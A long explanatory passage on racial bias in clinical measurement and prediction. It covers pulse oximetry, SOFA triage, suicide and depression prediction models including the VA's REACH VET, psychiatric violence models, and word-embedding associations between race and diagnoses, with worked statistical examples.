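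The study may understate the problem because everyone in it had an arterial blood test, which gave doctors a chance to catch the oximeter's mistake. Many patients never have one. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that occult hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on unequal clinical harm is insufficient for a firm conclusion.

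### From one reading to a lower priority

A single reading can affect several decisions in a row. The English home scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. A patient whose true figure was 92% but whose device read 93% would therefore not have been told to go to an emergency department.

If the patient goes anyway, the same error can lower a severity score. At this hypothetical hospital, an oxygen saturation of 92% or below adds 2 points, 93% or 94% adds 1 point, and anything higher adds none. A doctor comes at once for anyone with 4 points.

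| | Patient with light skin | Patient with dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| True oxygen saturation | 92% | 92% |
| Oximeter reading | 92% | 93% |
| Points for oxygen | 2 | 1 |
| Points for fast pulse and breathing | 2 | 2 |
| Total score | 4 | 3 |

The two patients are equally ill, but an error of one percentage point, well within the range that Martin and colleagues measured, sends only one of them to the front of the queue. The steps are plausible, but the systematic review notes that studies have generally measured misleading readings and their consequences separately instead of following the whole sequence.

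The same error enters any AI model that uses oxygen saturation as an input, as Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Leaving out race doesn't help. In the Michigan data, a race-blind model would put the chance of dangerously low oxygen at about 5% for anyone with a reading between 92% and 96%, which is less than half the rate among Black patients with those readings. A model could correct part of the error if it knew the patient's race, but a measurement of skin tone would be more direct.

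An oximeter without the error would be better still. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, tested a device that uses lasers instead of the usual LEDs. The title's claim is rather strong for a pilot study of 18 people by a company's own research department.

### Rationing by SOFA score

Many US hospitals prepared for shortages during the pandemic by writing triage protocols. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* describes these protocols as attempts to get the greatest benefit from limited resources. Many state plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up points for failing organs to estimate a patient's chance of dying in hospital. A high severity score brings help sooner in ordinary care, but under these plans it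 could mean that a ventilator went to another patient who seemed more likely to survive.

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested the SOFA score on 95,549 intensive care patients. Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score, so SOFA overestimated their risk and the triage rules ranked them too low. The kidney component may contribute to this error because it depends partly on creatinine, the blood measurement that also caused problems in the kidney equations.

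*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that Black patients at the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System had greater odds than White patients of a score of 6 or more. On its own, this is weaker evidence of bias, because the Black patients may have been sicker when they arrived. Miller and colleagues compared scores with deaths, which reveals errors in the score.

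The oximeter's error would work in the opposite direction. If staff used an oximeter reading for the lung component, a Black patient with undetected low oxygen would score too few points and so get higher priority for a ventilator. The two errors can't be assumed to cancel out, because they needn't affect the same patients, and someone whose low oxygen goes unnoticed may never reach intensive care to be scored.

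How much these problems would change who gets a ventilator depends on the hospital's triage rules. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two sets of guidelines to past patients who didn't have COVID. One gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of admissions and the other to 8.9%, and both put a slightly higher percentage of non-White patients in that category. But the two guidelines gave the lowest priority to substantially different patients, so a patient's priority could have depended on which one the hospital had adopted.

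## Predicting suicide, depression and violence in psychiatry

Psychiatrists can't check most of their diagnoses against a physical test, the way researchers can check a pulse oximeter against a blood sample. The diagnoses depend on what patients say, how they behave and how a clinician interprets both. If clinicians interpret the same behaviour differently in Black and White patients, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn that difference.

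### Schizophrenia or a mood disorder

Schizophrenia involves lasting psychosis, such as delusions or hallucinations. Bipolar disorder is a mood disorder with periods of mania and depression. *Racial differences in pathways to care preceding first episode mania or psychosis* points out that their symptoms overlap, because people with mania can become psychotic and people with schizophrenia can have mood symptoms. A doctor could reasonably suspect either disorder in a man who comes to an emergency department after four nights without sleep, talking fast and hearing voices.

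Doctors in the US diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in White ones. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* adds that Black people have lower recorded rates of mood disorders, although there is evidence that these illnesses may be more severe and last longer in minority patients.

*Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* gives national figures from 1,155 visits to doctors' offices between 2010 and 2015. Black patients accounted for 24% of the visits for schizophrenia, 26% of those for unspecified psychosis and 17% of those for schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with mood symptoms. Black people make up about 13% of the population, so their rate of visits for schizophrenia was roughly twice that of everyone else:

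(0.24 / 0.13) / (0.76 / 0.87) = 2.1

The same calculation gives 1.4 for schizoaffective disorder, the only one of the three diagnoses that requires a doctor to notice mood symptoms. These estimates are rough because they count visits instead of people, leave out hospital wards and don't compare patients with similar symptoms.

Some researchers blame clinicians' bias. *The weaponization of medicine* gives the example of a patient who says people are out to get him. A White psychologist may hear a paranoid delusion, while a Black psychologist may find the remark reasonable from someone the police have stopped seven times in a month. Clinicians may also use a higher threshold for diagnosing bipolar disorder in Black patients and attribute the symptoms to schizophrenia instead. Part of the gap could also be real, if poverty and discrimination make psychosis more common.

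Population surveys find few significant differences in rates of bipolar disorder between racial groups, which suggests that clinicians are missing it in Black patients. But those surveys included so few people with the illness that they could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

The explanations have opposite implications for a model. If misdiagnosis causes the gap, a model that predicts more schizophrenia among Black patients will repeat the mistake, and some of those patients will get the wrong drugs. If the gap is real, forcing the predictions to be equal will miss people who are ill. Medical records can't settle the question because they contain only the diagnosis that the doctor chose. (Word embeddings, which also link race with diagnoses, inherit the same uncertainty from text.)

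### Suicide within 90 days of a visit

A death seems a much more reliable label than a diagnosis. Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, tested how well models could predict suicide in the 90 days after an outpatient mental health visit. They used data on 13,980,570 visits by 1,433,543 patients aged 13 or over at seven large US health systems from January 2009 to September 2017. They trained the models on a random half of the patients and tested them on the rest.

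One model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with a method called LASSO that discards the less useful ones. The other was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up interactions between inputs. Both used diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts, use of services, answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and demographic details including race and ethnicity.

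The AUC here is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random visit that was followed by suicide than to a random visit that wasn't. The table's figures come from the paper's abstract, which gives 95% confidence intervals for three groups, and from Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
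|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 0.828 (0.815 to 0.840) | 0.812 (0.800 to 0.826) |
| Hispanic | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.18 | 0.599 (0.513 to 0.686) | 0.642 (0.579 to 0.710) |
| None recorded | 5.71 | 0.640 (0.598 to 0.681) | 0.676 (0.638 to 0.714) |

Coley told Psychiatric News that the team had expected the random forest to be more accurate across racial groups, but it wasn't.

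The gap in sensitivity is much larger. If a health system flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, it would catch these shares of the visits that were followed by suicide:

| Recorded race or ethnicity | Sensitivity, logistic regression | Sensitivity, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| White | 62.2% (59.2% to 65.0%) | 52.8% (50.0% to 55.8%) |
| None recorded | 27.5% (21.0% to 34.7%) | 29.3% (22.8% to 36.5%) |
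| Black | 10.0% (0% to 23.0%) | 6.7% (0% to 16.7%) |

The 6.7% figure for Black patients therefore comes from the random forest with the threshold at the 90th percentile. It is easy to confuse with the figure of about 7% in *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), an announcement by Coley's employer, Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute. That figure covers Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients and comes from flagging only the top 5% of visits. At that threshold, the model detected nearly half of suicides among White patients. The medical news site MDedge reports different sensitivities for the second model (41% for White patients, 3% for Black patients and 7% for American Indian or Alaskan Native patients) without stating the threshold.

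### Why a fair AUC can go with low sensitivity

The model's sensitivity was 10% for Black patients and 62% for White patients, although its AUCs were much closer, at 0.775 and 0.828. This can happen because the AUC for Black patients measures only how well the model ranks their visits against each other, while sensitivity depends on a threshold applied to all patients' visits.

If the threshold is a predicted risk of 5 suicides per 10,000 visits, a White patient's visit is flagged at about twice the average risk for White patients, but a Black patient's visit is flagged only at about nine times the average for Black patients. This is because the recorded suicide rate after Black patients' visits was only about a fifth as high. A model that has race among its inputs can learn this difference directly. Even a model that ranked Black patients well and predicted their recorded risk accurately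 would flag few of them, for the same reason that the calibrated score in the example of groups A and B missed most of group B's ill patients.

The researchers also tested separate thresholds for each group, which would flag more Black patients. But suicide is so rare that nearly all the alerts would be false. The test half contained 578,508 visits by Black patients, so flagging the tenth with the highest predicted risk would mean about 57,900 alerts. Even if those included every visit that was followed by suicide, there would be about 1,900 alerts for each such visit. That may be acceptable if an alert leads to a friendly phone call, but much less so if it leads to a police visit or a locked ward.

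The results for patients with no recorded race are harder to attribute to a low base rate, because these patients had the highest suicide rate of any group. They made about 4% of the visits in the test half, but across the whole study they accounted for 10% of the visits that were followed by suicide. Psychiatric News Alert's *Suicide Prediction Models May Exacerbate Racial Health Disparities* (2021) lists reasons why race may go unrecorded, including that patients had too few visits for staff to ask, that no category fitted them, and that staff never asked. Patients with few visits also leave a model little data to learn from. An auditor who excluded these patients would omit the group most at risk.

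### About 30 visits

The study is very large, but its results for Black patients depend on very few events. There were 768 suicides within 90 days of 3,143 visits, and Black patients made only 65 of those visits. About half of the 65 should have been in the half of the data used for testing. The published sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% are consistent with 3 and 2 visits out of 30, so the two models' results for Black patients seem to differ by a single visit.

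Those 30 visits also came from fewer than 30 people, perhaps only seven or so, since the average suicide in the study followed about four visits. An interval of 0% to 16.7%, or 0 to 5 visits in 30, is roughly what one would get by treating the visits as independent. Visits before the same death are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Still, the upper limits for Black patients are so far below the lower limits for White patients that chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

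The models also had few suicides by Black patients to learn from. White patients made 68% of the visits that were followed by suicide and Black patients made 2%, so training mostly rewarded the models for predicting suicides by White patients. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute offers three further explanations. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health care, which leaves gaps in their records. Clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat mental illness in those who do get care. Officials may also record some suicides in these groups as accidents.

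That last problem makes the label less reliable than it appears. Classifying a death as suicide requires a judgement about intent, which may be very uncertain after an overdose or a drowning. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study of written case reports on violent deaths in 37 US states. The researchers identified suicides among Black people considerably better when they built their model from reports about Black people, which suggests that a general model misses some of these deaths.

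Misclassified deaths could make the measured sensitivity too high or too low. Suppose the test half included 10 more visits by Black patients before suicides that officials had recorded as accidents. If those patients had hardly any psychiatric history, the logistic regression would probably have missed them all, and its true sensitivity would be 3 in 40, or 7.5%. If they had long histories and the model flagged half of them, it would be 8 in 40, or 20%. Misclassified deaths in the training data would also have led the model to underestimate how often Black patients die by suicide.

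Hospital records can miss suicides. Reports from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities identify only about one in three suicides among the veterans in their care, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by VA researcher McCarthy. The department therefore also checks death certificates.

### Other suicide models

Neither of Coley's models was in clinical use. Kaiser Permanente in Washington State uses a different model to predict suicide attempts, and its own audit found no racial or ethnic disparities in the model's performance.

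Some of the same researchers later got a more reassuring result for suicide deaths, with a model that performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) also used data from seven health systems, covering 2,069,170 emergency visits with a diagnosis of mental illness or self-harm. Suicide followed 899 of these visits within 90 days. The best logistic regression, with inputs selected from about 2,500 candidates, reached an AUC of 0.823 (0.810 to 0.836). The 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk included 34.8% of those followed by suicide.

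The setting may explain the difference, because all the patients in the emergency study had just received a relevant diagnosis, so the model may have depended less on whether earlier doctors had recognised their illness. But "similar" is a weak finding if there were few suicides among Black patients, because even a large gap might not be statistically significant. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, for example, found that the performance of its suicide models varied by race, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide.

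Suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths, so models that predict them are easier to audit if there are enough patients. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 200 of 36,603 Black adolescents had attempted suicide. A model based on a questionnaire had an AUC of 0.79 (0.76 to 0.83) for Black adolescents and 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) for White ones, a difference that wasn't significant. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* found comparable error rates for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who took opioids. By contrast, *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports a sensitivity of zero for Black patients in some tests and calls this unfair treatment. One of its two target groups included twelve Black patients with an attempt, and the other included only one, so sensitivity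 for Black patients in that group could only be 0% or 100%.

A model can also underestimate Black patients' risk without missing unusually many of them. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* tested a model of suicide attempts running in the background of a medical centre's live record system. In the highest risk group, clinicians would have had to screen 373 White patients or 176 Black patients to find one who later attempted suicide. Black patients in that group were therefore about twice as likely as White patients to attempt suicide, much as Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same cost-based score. These figures don't show how many people who attempted suicide scored below the group's threshold.

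### The veterans' model

The VA has used a suicide risk model called REACH VET across its hospitals since 2017. Every month, the model scores patients' health records and identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. A coordinator alerts each veteran's clinician, who reviews the veteran's care and contacts the veteran. The original version used 61 variables and flagged about 6,700 people a month.

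Race was one of the variables in the VA's suicide prevention algorithm. The Fuller Project's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) found that being a man, especially a White man, raised the score. Being divorced or widowed also raised it, but only for men. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, said these were stronger predictors in the model than the clinical factors known to affect women. Developers had considered including military sexual trauma but left it out because it wasn't among the most powerful predictors.

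As in the kidney equation, the race term could put two people with otherwise identical records on opposite sides of the threshold. The term makes the ranking more accurate if White veterans do die by suicide more often than Black veterans with the same records, but if officials have misrecorded many Black veterans' suicides as accidents, it carries that error into the predictions and ranks Black veterans' risk too low.

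According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), the VA said it had tested the model to ensure that it estimated risk fairly across demographic groups. But the VA had declined to give The Fuller Project data on which veterans the model flagged, so outsiders had little data to check this claim.

Being flagged brings some benefits. McCarthy reports that veterans in the programme completed more appointments, were more likely to get a safety plan, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. However, neither the first evaluation nor a follow-up found a significant effect on deaths.

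The REACH VET programme selects only 0.1% of patients, so it can't reach most of those who will die by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths, and that only 0.05% of the patients it identified died by suicide. The model still found 1.9% of the deaths, about 19 times as many as selecting the same number of patients at random would.

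The VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Its developers used records of more than 7 million veterans and 650 inputs on patients' health, demographics and local areas. With that many inputs, the model could recover much of the information about race that the VA removed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports "equitable performance across demographic groups", but the summary gives no figures by race. It would be far more useful if it gave the model's sensitivity for Black veterans and the number of deaths behind that figure.

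### Postpartum depression

Depression is common enough to avoid the problem of small numbers, but the labels are again a problem. Many models of postpartum depression learn from recorded diagnoses and prescriptions, which show who got treatment. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* that White women are more likely than Black and Latina women to start mental health care after a birth, receive follow-up care and refill prescriptions. Models trained on such records have predicted a higher risk for White women than for Black women, although women from minority groups have higher rates of these disorders. Wong and colleagues compare this to using cost as a measure of need.

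A common repair is reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others. Each patient's weight depends on her race and her label:

weight = P(race) × P(label) / P(race and label)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination of race and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose the data include 1,000 White and 1,000 Black mothers, and depression is recorded for 200 of the White mothers and 100 of the Black mothers. If race and recorded depression were unrelated, each group would have 150 cases. Each White mother with recorded depression gets a weight of 150/200, or 0.75, and each Black mother with recorded depression gets 150/100, or 1.5. Among mothers without a diagnosis, White mothers get a weight of 1.06 and Black mothers 0.94. In the weighted data, both groups have a recorded depression rate of 15%.

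Reweighing does not identify undiagnosed patients. It gives diagnosed Black mothers more weight, which will help undiagnosed ones only if their records are similar. It also aims for equal rates of depression across groups, so if depression is more common among Black mothers, the adjusted model will still underestimate their risk. *Preparing for the bedside*, which tested three versions of reweighing and two ways of removing race in a model intended for clinical use, acknowledges that the recorded rates of depression at the hospital it studied probably reflected treatment rather than illness.

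Wong and colleagues instead trained models on 19,430 patients' answers to a depression questionnaire, which Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles gives to all mothers after a live birth. This label did not depend on whether a doctor had diagnosed the patient. The models no longer favoured White women. They flagged minority patients more often, by an average of 23.8 percentage points, and their false negative rate for those patients was 18.4 points lower.

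This is an improvement in direction, but the difference is suspiciously large. The odds of a positive screen were 1.47 times as high for minority patients as for non-Hispanic White patients on one questionnaire and 1.38 times as high on the other. Odds ratios that small can't correspond to a gap of more than about 10 percentage points, so the models seem to have exaggerated the real difference. They missed fewer minority patients partly because they flagged so many more of them. Adding reweighing shrank the gap in flags to 2.2 points, which is probably too small.

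The models were also weak, with average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64. Questionnaires have their own bias. Earlier studies found that low-income urban Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses, and recommended lower cutoffs. Wong and colleagues think this bias is easier to adjust for than missed diagnoses.

A model can have a high AUC for a group and still underestimate that group's risk. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, the model was best at ranking Black patients by risk (an AUC of 0.92, against 0.74 for White patients), but it systematically underestimated Black patients' risk. Adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved neither the ranking nor the calibration.

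### Depression in social media posts

Some researchers hope to detect depression from the way people write, without waiting for a diagnosis. Depressed people tend to focus on themselves, and many studies have found that they use "I" and "me" more often. Most of this evidence came from platforms with a high proportion of White users.

In 2024, Sunny Rai, Sharath Chandra Guntuku and colleagues studied how depression relates to language in Facebook posts by Black and White Americans. They told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that White users with more severe depression used "I" more often, but Black users did not. Models that predicted depression from language performed fairly well on White users and poorly on Black users.

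The models still performed poorly on Black users when the researchers trained them on Black users' posts, so developers' usual response to this kind of failure, collecting more data from the group that the model serves badly, didn't help. The posts apparently contained little that the models could use. A clinic that relied on such a tool would therefore overlook many depressed Black patients, because their low scores would make them look well.

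Rai's suggested explanation is that depression doesn't show up in Black participants' social media language, though Guntuku says the team doesn't know the exact reason. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, thinks the setting matters more. Facebook is public, many people consider disclosing mental illness taboo, and racism may give Black users extra reason to be careful. They might express depression in private conversation but not in their posts. If De Freitas is right, a model could still work on what patients tell a therapist, but developers would have to test that separately.

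### Violence and restraint on wards

Staff on a psychiatric ward may use a prediction of violence to decide whom to watch, sedate, isolate or physically restrain, so the main harm to patients comes from false alarms rather than missed cases.

In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) trained models on clinical notes from two Dutch psychiatric institutions. The AUCs were 0.797 and 0.764, but they fell significantly when the team tested a model from one institution on patients from the other. Other studies are much smaller. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, a review of this research, describes one based on 48 violent acts by 32 patients, and another that predicted violent offending among 370 patients with schizophrenia but had no separate test data.

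Evidence on race is scarce. The closest result in *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* is for a model that predicts psychiatric readmission. Its error rate was highest for Black patients, but the differences between racial groups weren't statistically significant. Concern about racial bias in predicting ward violence is therefore based mostly on reasoning about how these models work.

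The label is the most obvious weakness, because staff decide whom to restrain and which incidents to write down. In a hypothetical hospital with 100 Black and 100 White patients, 10 in each group become violent. Staff restrain all 20, along with 2 White and 8 Black patients who shouted but hurt nobody. A model trained to predict restraint will learn an average risk of 12% for White patients and 18% for Black patients, although violence is equally common in both groups. If staff then watch patients with high scores more closely, they will notice more shouting among them, and next year's records will seem to confirm the prediction.

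Bias in patient records can add to the bias in a model's predictions. If a model treats a schizophrenia diagnosis as a sign of danger, a Black patient whose doctor mistook bipolar disorder for schizophrenia will get a higher violence score because of the mistake. Models that read clinical notes may also pick up the negative language that some clinicians use about Black patients.

An auditor looking for this harm should compare false positive rates across racial groups, because a check of sensitivity alone could miss it. Suppose 5% of patients in each group become violent and a model catches 70% of them. If it wrongly flags 20% of nonviolent White patients and 30% of nonviolent Black patients, then among every 1,000 patients in each group it will correctly flag 35, but it will wrongly flag 190 White patients and 285 Black patients. Staff may never learn which flagged patients would have stayed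 calm, particularly if they sedate them first.

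## How word embeddings link race with psychiatric diagnoses

A model that processes clinical notes or social media posts must first turn words into numbers. During the 2010s, developers often used static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In some of the most widely used embeddings, racial labels lie close to particular psychiatric diagnoses, a pattern that is easy to show but hard to interpret.

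### From neighbouring words to vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the word's position in a space of typically 50 to 300 dimensions. The method assumes that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings. "Schizophrenia" and "bipolar" both appear near "diagnosed", "medication" and "psychiatrist", so their vectors should be close together even if no sentence contains both words.

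Word2Vec, which Google released in 2013, starts with random vectors and works through a large collection of text one word at a time. In its skip-gram version, it uses each word's vector to predict the few words on either side. It adjusts the vectors slightly so that the word's dot product with its real neighbours rises and its dot product with randomly chosen words falls. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.) After billions of adjustments, words with similar neighbours have vectors that point in similar directions.

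GloVe, developed at Stanford, counts first. If X_ij is the number of times word j appears near word i, the software looks for vectors w and c, and constants a and b, that come as close as possible to this for every pair of words:

w_i · c_j + a_i + b_j = log X_ij

Here w_i is the vector for word i, c_j is the vector for word j as a neighbour, and the constants account for some words being common everywhere. Suppose "schizophrenia" appears near "Black" 40 times and near "White" 20 times, and the two labels are otherwise equally common. The dot product with "schizophrenia" must then be higher for "Black" than for "White" by log 40 − log 20, or 0.69.

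The counts don't show why the words appeared together. A newspaper investigation into doctors who wrongly diagnose Black patients with schizophrenia raises the count just as much as an article that repeats the stereotype. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Rodman of 3,105 New York Times articles with "equality" in the headline. Between 1855 and 1955, "social" moved away from "equality" as writers stopped using "social equality" as a euphemism connected with racial segregation. The vectors can track only changes in usage, such as this one.

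### Closeness and analogies

Researchers usually measure how close two words are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In an invented two-dimensional embedding, "depression" is at (2, 6) and "electroshock" is at (4, 3). Their dot product is 2 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 26 and their lengths are 6.32 and 5, so their similarity is 0.82.

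Embeddings can also complete analogies. If w1 is to w2 as w3 is to w4, the step from w1 to w2 should match the step from w3 to w4, which gives:

w4 = w2 − w1 + w3

In the standard example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a point near "queen". If the invented embedding also has "White" at (1, 2) and "Black" at (2, 2), the question "White is to depression as Black is to what?" gives (2, 6) − (1, 2) + (2, 2) = (3, 6). "Depression" has a similarity of 0.99 with that point and "electroshock" has 0.89, so the best answer is "depression". But the standard code excludes words that were in the question, so it returns "electroshock".

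Swapping the two labels shows how much race contributes to the similarity. The sum becomes (1, 6), and its similarity to "electroshock" falls from 0.89 to 0.72. This drop measures the racial association, while the original 0.89 mostly reflects how close "electroshock" is to "depression".

### Straw and Callison-Burch's results

In *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, Straw and Callison-Burch (2020) tested analogies on Google's 300-dimensional Word2Vec vectors, which were trained on about 100 billion words of news and cover 3 million words and phrases. "White is to depression as Black is to" returned "undergone_electroshock_therapy" with a similarity of 0.524, followed by "depressive_illnesses" (0.511) and "Compulsive_gambling" (0.499). "British is to depression as Irish is to" returned "alcoholism" (0.477).

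They also took a list of psychiatric conditions and found the one closest to each racial or national label. These are some of the results:

| Label | Closest condition | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Native_american | substance abuse | 0.272 |
| Latino | substance abuse | 0.224 |
| African_american | schizoaffective disorder | 0.182 |
| Hispanic | ADHD | 0.178 |
| English | schizoaffective disorder | 0.129 |
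| Black | bipolar disorder | 0.128 |
| White | alcoholism | 0.112 |
| Asian | compulsive hoarding | 0.095 |

The paper also reviewed 52 articles on language software in mental health. Only two checked their models for this kind of bias, and none broke down its results by demographic group. This is probably the paper's most solid finding, because it doesn't depend on how word vectors are interpreted.

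### How far to trust them

Diagnostic patterns in American clinics do not seem to fully explain these associations. "African_american" is closest to schizoaffective disorder, which is consistent with US doctors diagnosing psychotic disorders more often in Black patients. But "English" is also closest to schizoaffective disorder, and nobody has suggested that psychiatrists overdiagnose it in English people. "Black" is closest to bipolar disorder, which US doctors seem to miss in Black patients. If the vectors simply reflected clinical practice, "African_american" and "Black" should be closest to the same condition, because they refer to largely the same people.

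Word2Vec has one vector for each spelling, whatever the word means, so the vector for "Black" mixes the racial label with the colour, the surname and Black Friday. "White" has the same problem. Straw and Callison-Burch combined the upper-case and lower-case versions of each label, which adds more uses.

The researchers chose analogies over a stricter method because open-ended questions might reveal biases nobody had thought to look for. They acknowledge that this choice prevents them from reporting statistical significance, although their abstract refers to "significant biases". They checked the GloVe results by repeating the analysis with 200 and 300 dimensions instead of 50, but this check did not cover the Word2Vec results on race.

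Random vectors provide a crude benchmark. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 300 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058, and the highest similarity between a label and 20 random directions would average about 0.11. The figures for "White" (0.112) and "Black" (0.128) are barely above that, while the figure for "African_american" stands out more. Real word vectors aren't random, so a proper test would compare the racial labels with many irrelevant words, such as "Tuesday" or "carpet", and measure how often those words are as close to a diagnosis.

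The electroshock result is weaker still because the phrase evidently lies near "depression" even when the analogy doesn't mention race. In *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?*, Lange, Koliousis and colleagues (2025) used the same Google vectors to complete the analogy "healthy is to employable as depression is to what?" The seventh answer was "undergone electroshock therapy", with a similarity of 0.458. Some of the 0.524 therefore has nothing to do with race, but how much is unknown because Straw and Callison-Burch don't report the result with the labels swapped.

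The phrase also scored only 0.012 higher than "depressive_illnesses". When Lange and colleagues asked "London is to England what Tokyo is to", the software correctly returned Japan (0.547), but the next answer was "Ronaldo", 0.035 behind. Since an irrelevant answer can score that close to the correct one, a gap of 0.012 is weak evidence.

### Analogies that can't give the fair answer

The rule against repeating words from the question affects every published analogy of this type. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, changed the code to allow repeats. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies with known answers fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the software returned the second term of the question. For example, "man is to doctor as woman is to" had given "gynecologist" and now gave "doctor". The usual rule prevents an embedding from returning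 "doctor" here, or "depression" when the question contains it, so the absence of those words is not fair evidence of bias.

Nissim and colleagues also discuss an analogy reported by Manzini and colleagues, "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had mistakenly run the query backwards, and the software had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". People looking for a stereotype in a list of ten or more candidates can usually find one. When Nissim's team tried to reproduce the results in a corrected version of Manzini's paper, some of the reported words were far down the list, including one at an average position of 212.

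Lange and colleagues defend the method by arguing that most words have synonyms, so an unbiased embedding can still give a fair answer under the rule, such as "physician" for "doctor". This is a reasonable reply, and it applies to the electroshock query, where "depressive_illnesses" was available and came second. But it doesn't address the noise in the rankings.

The GloVe results on race and suicide may depend more on the form of the labels than on the groups they name. Straw and Callison-Burch arranged racial labels on a line between "suicide" and "healthy". Starting from the suicide end, the order was "african_american", "native_american", "asian_american", "black", "white", "latinx", "asian" and "hispanic". The three labels that contain "american" came first, and "asian" was four places away from "asian_american". A label's closeness to "healthy" is also weak evidence that text describes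 the group as healthy. In a similar GloVe chart by Lange and colleagues, "obesity" was closer to the healthy end than "olympic gold medallist", presumably because articles about obesity talk about healthy eating.

### The association test

The stricter method that Straw and Callison-Burch passed over is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w, it takes the average similarity to one set of attributes minus the average similarity to the other:

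s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size is the difference between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of s across all the target words:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / SD of s

For example, suppose X contains two first names that are more common among Black Americans, and Y contains two that are more common among White Americans. The embedding has two dimensions, and the only attribute words are "schizophrenia", which lies along the horizontal axis, and "depression", which lies along the vertical axis.

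| Name | Vector | Similarity to "schizophrenia" | Similarity to "depression" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darnell | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Keisha | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Emily | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Brad | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The averages are 0.44 and −0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the effect size d is about 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. A permutation test measures how often a random division of the names would produce a difference this large. Four names can be divided into two ordered pairs in only six ways, and one of the six is the real division. The p-value is therefore 1 in 6, so the effect isn't statistically significant even though it is large. With eight names on each side there would be 12,870 divisions, and a large effect would be much stronger evidence.

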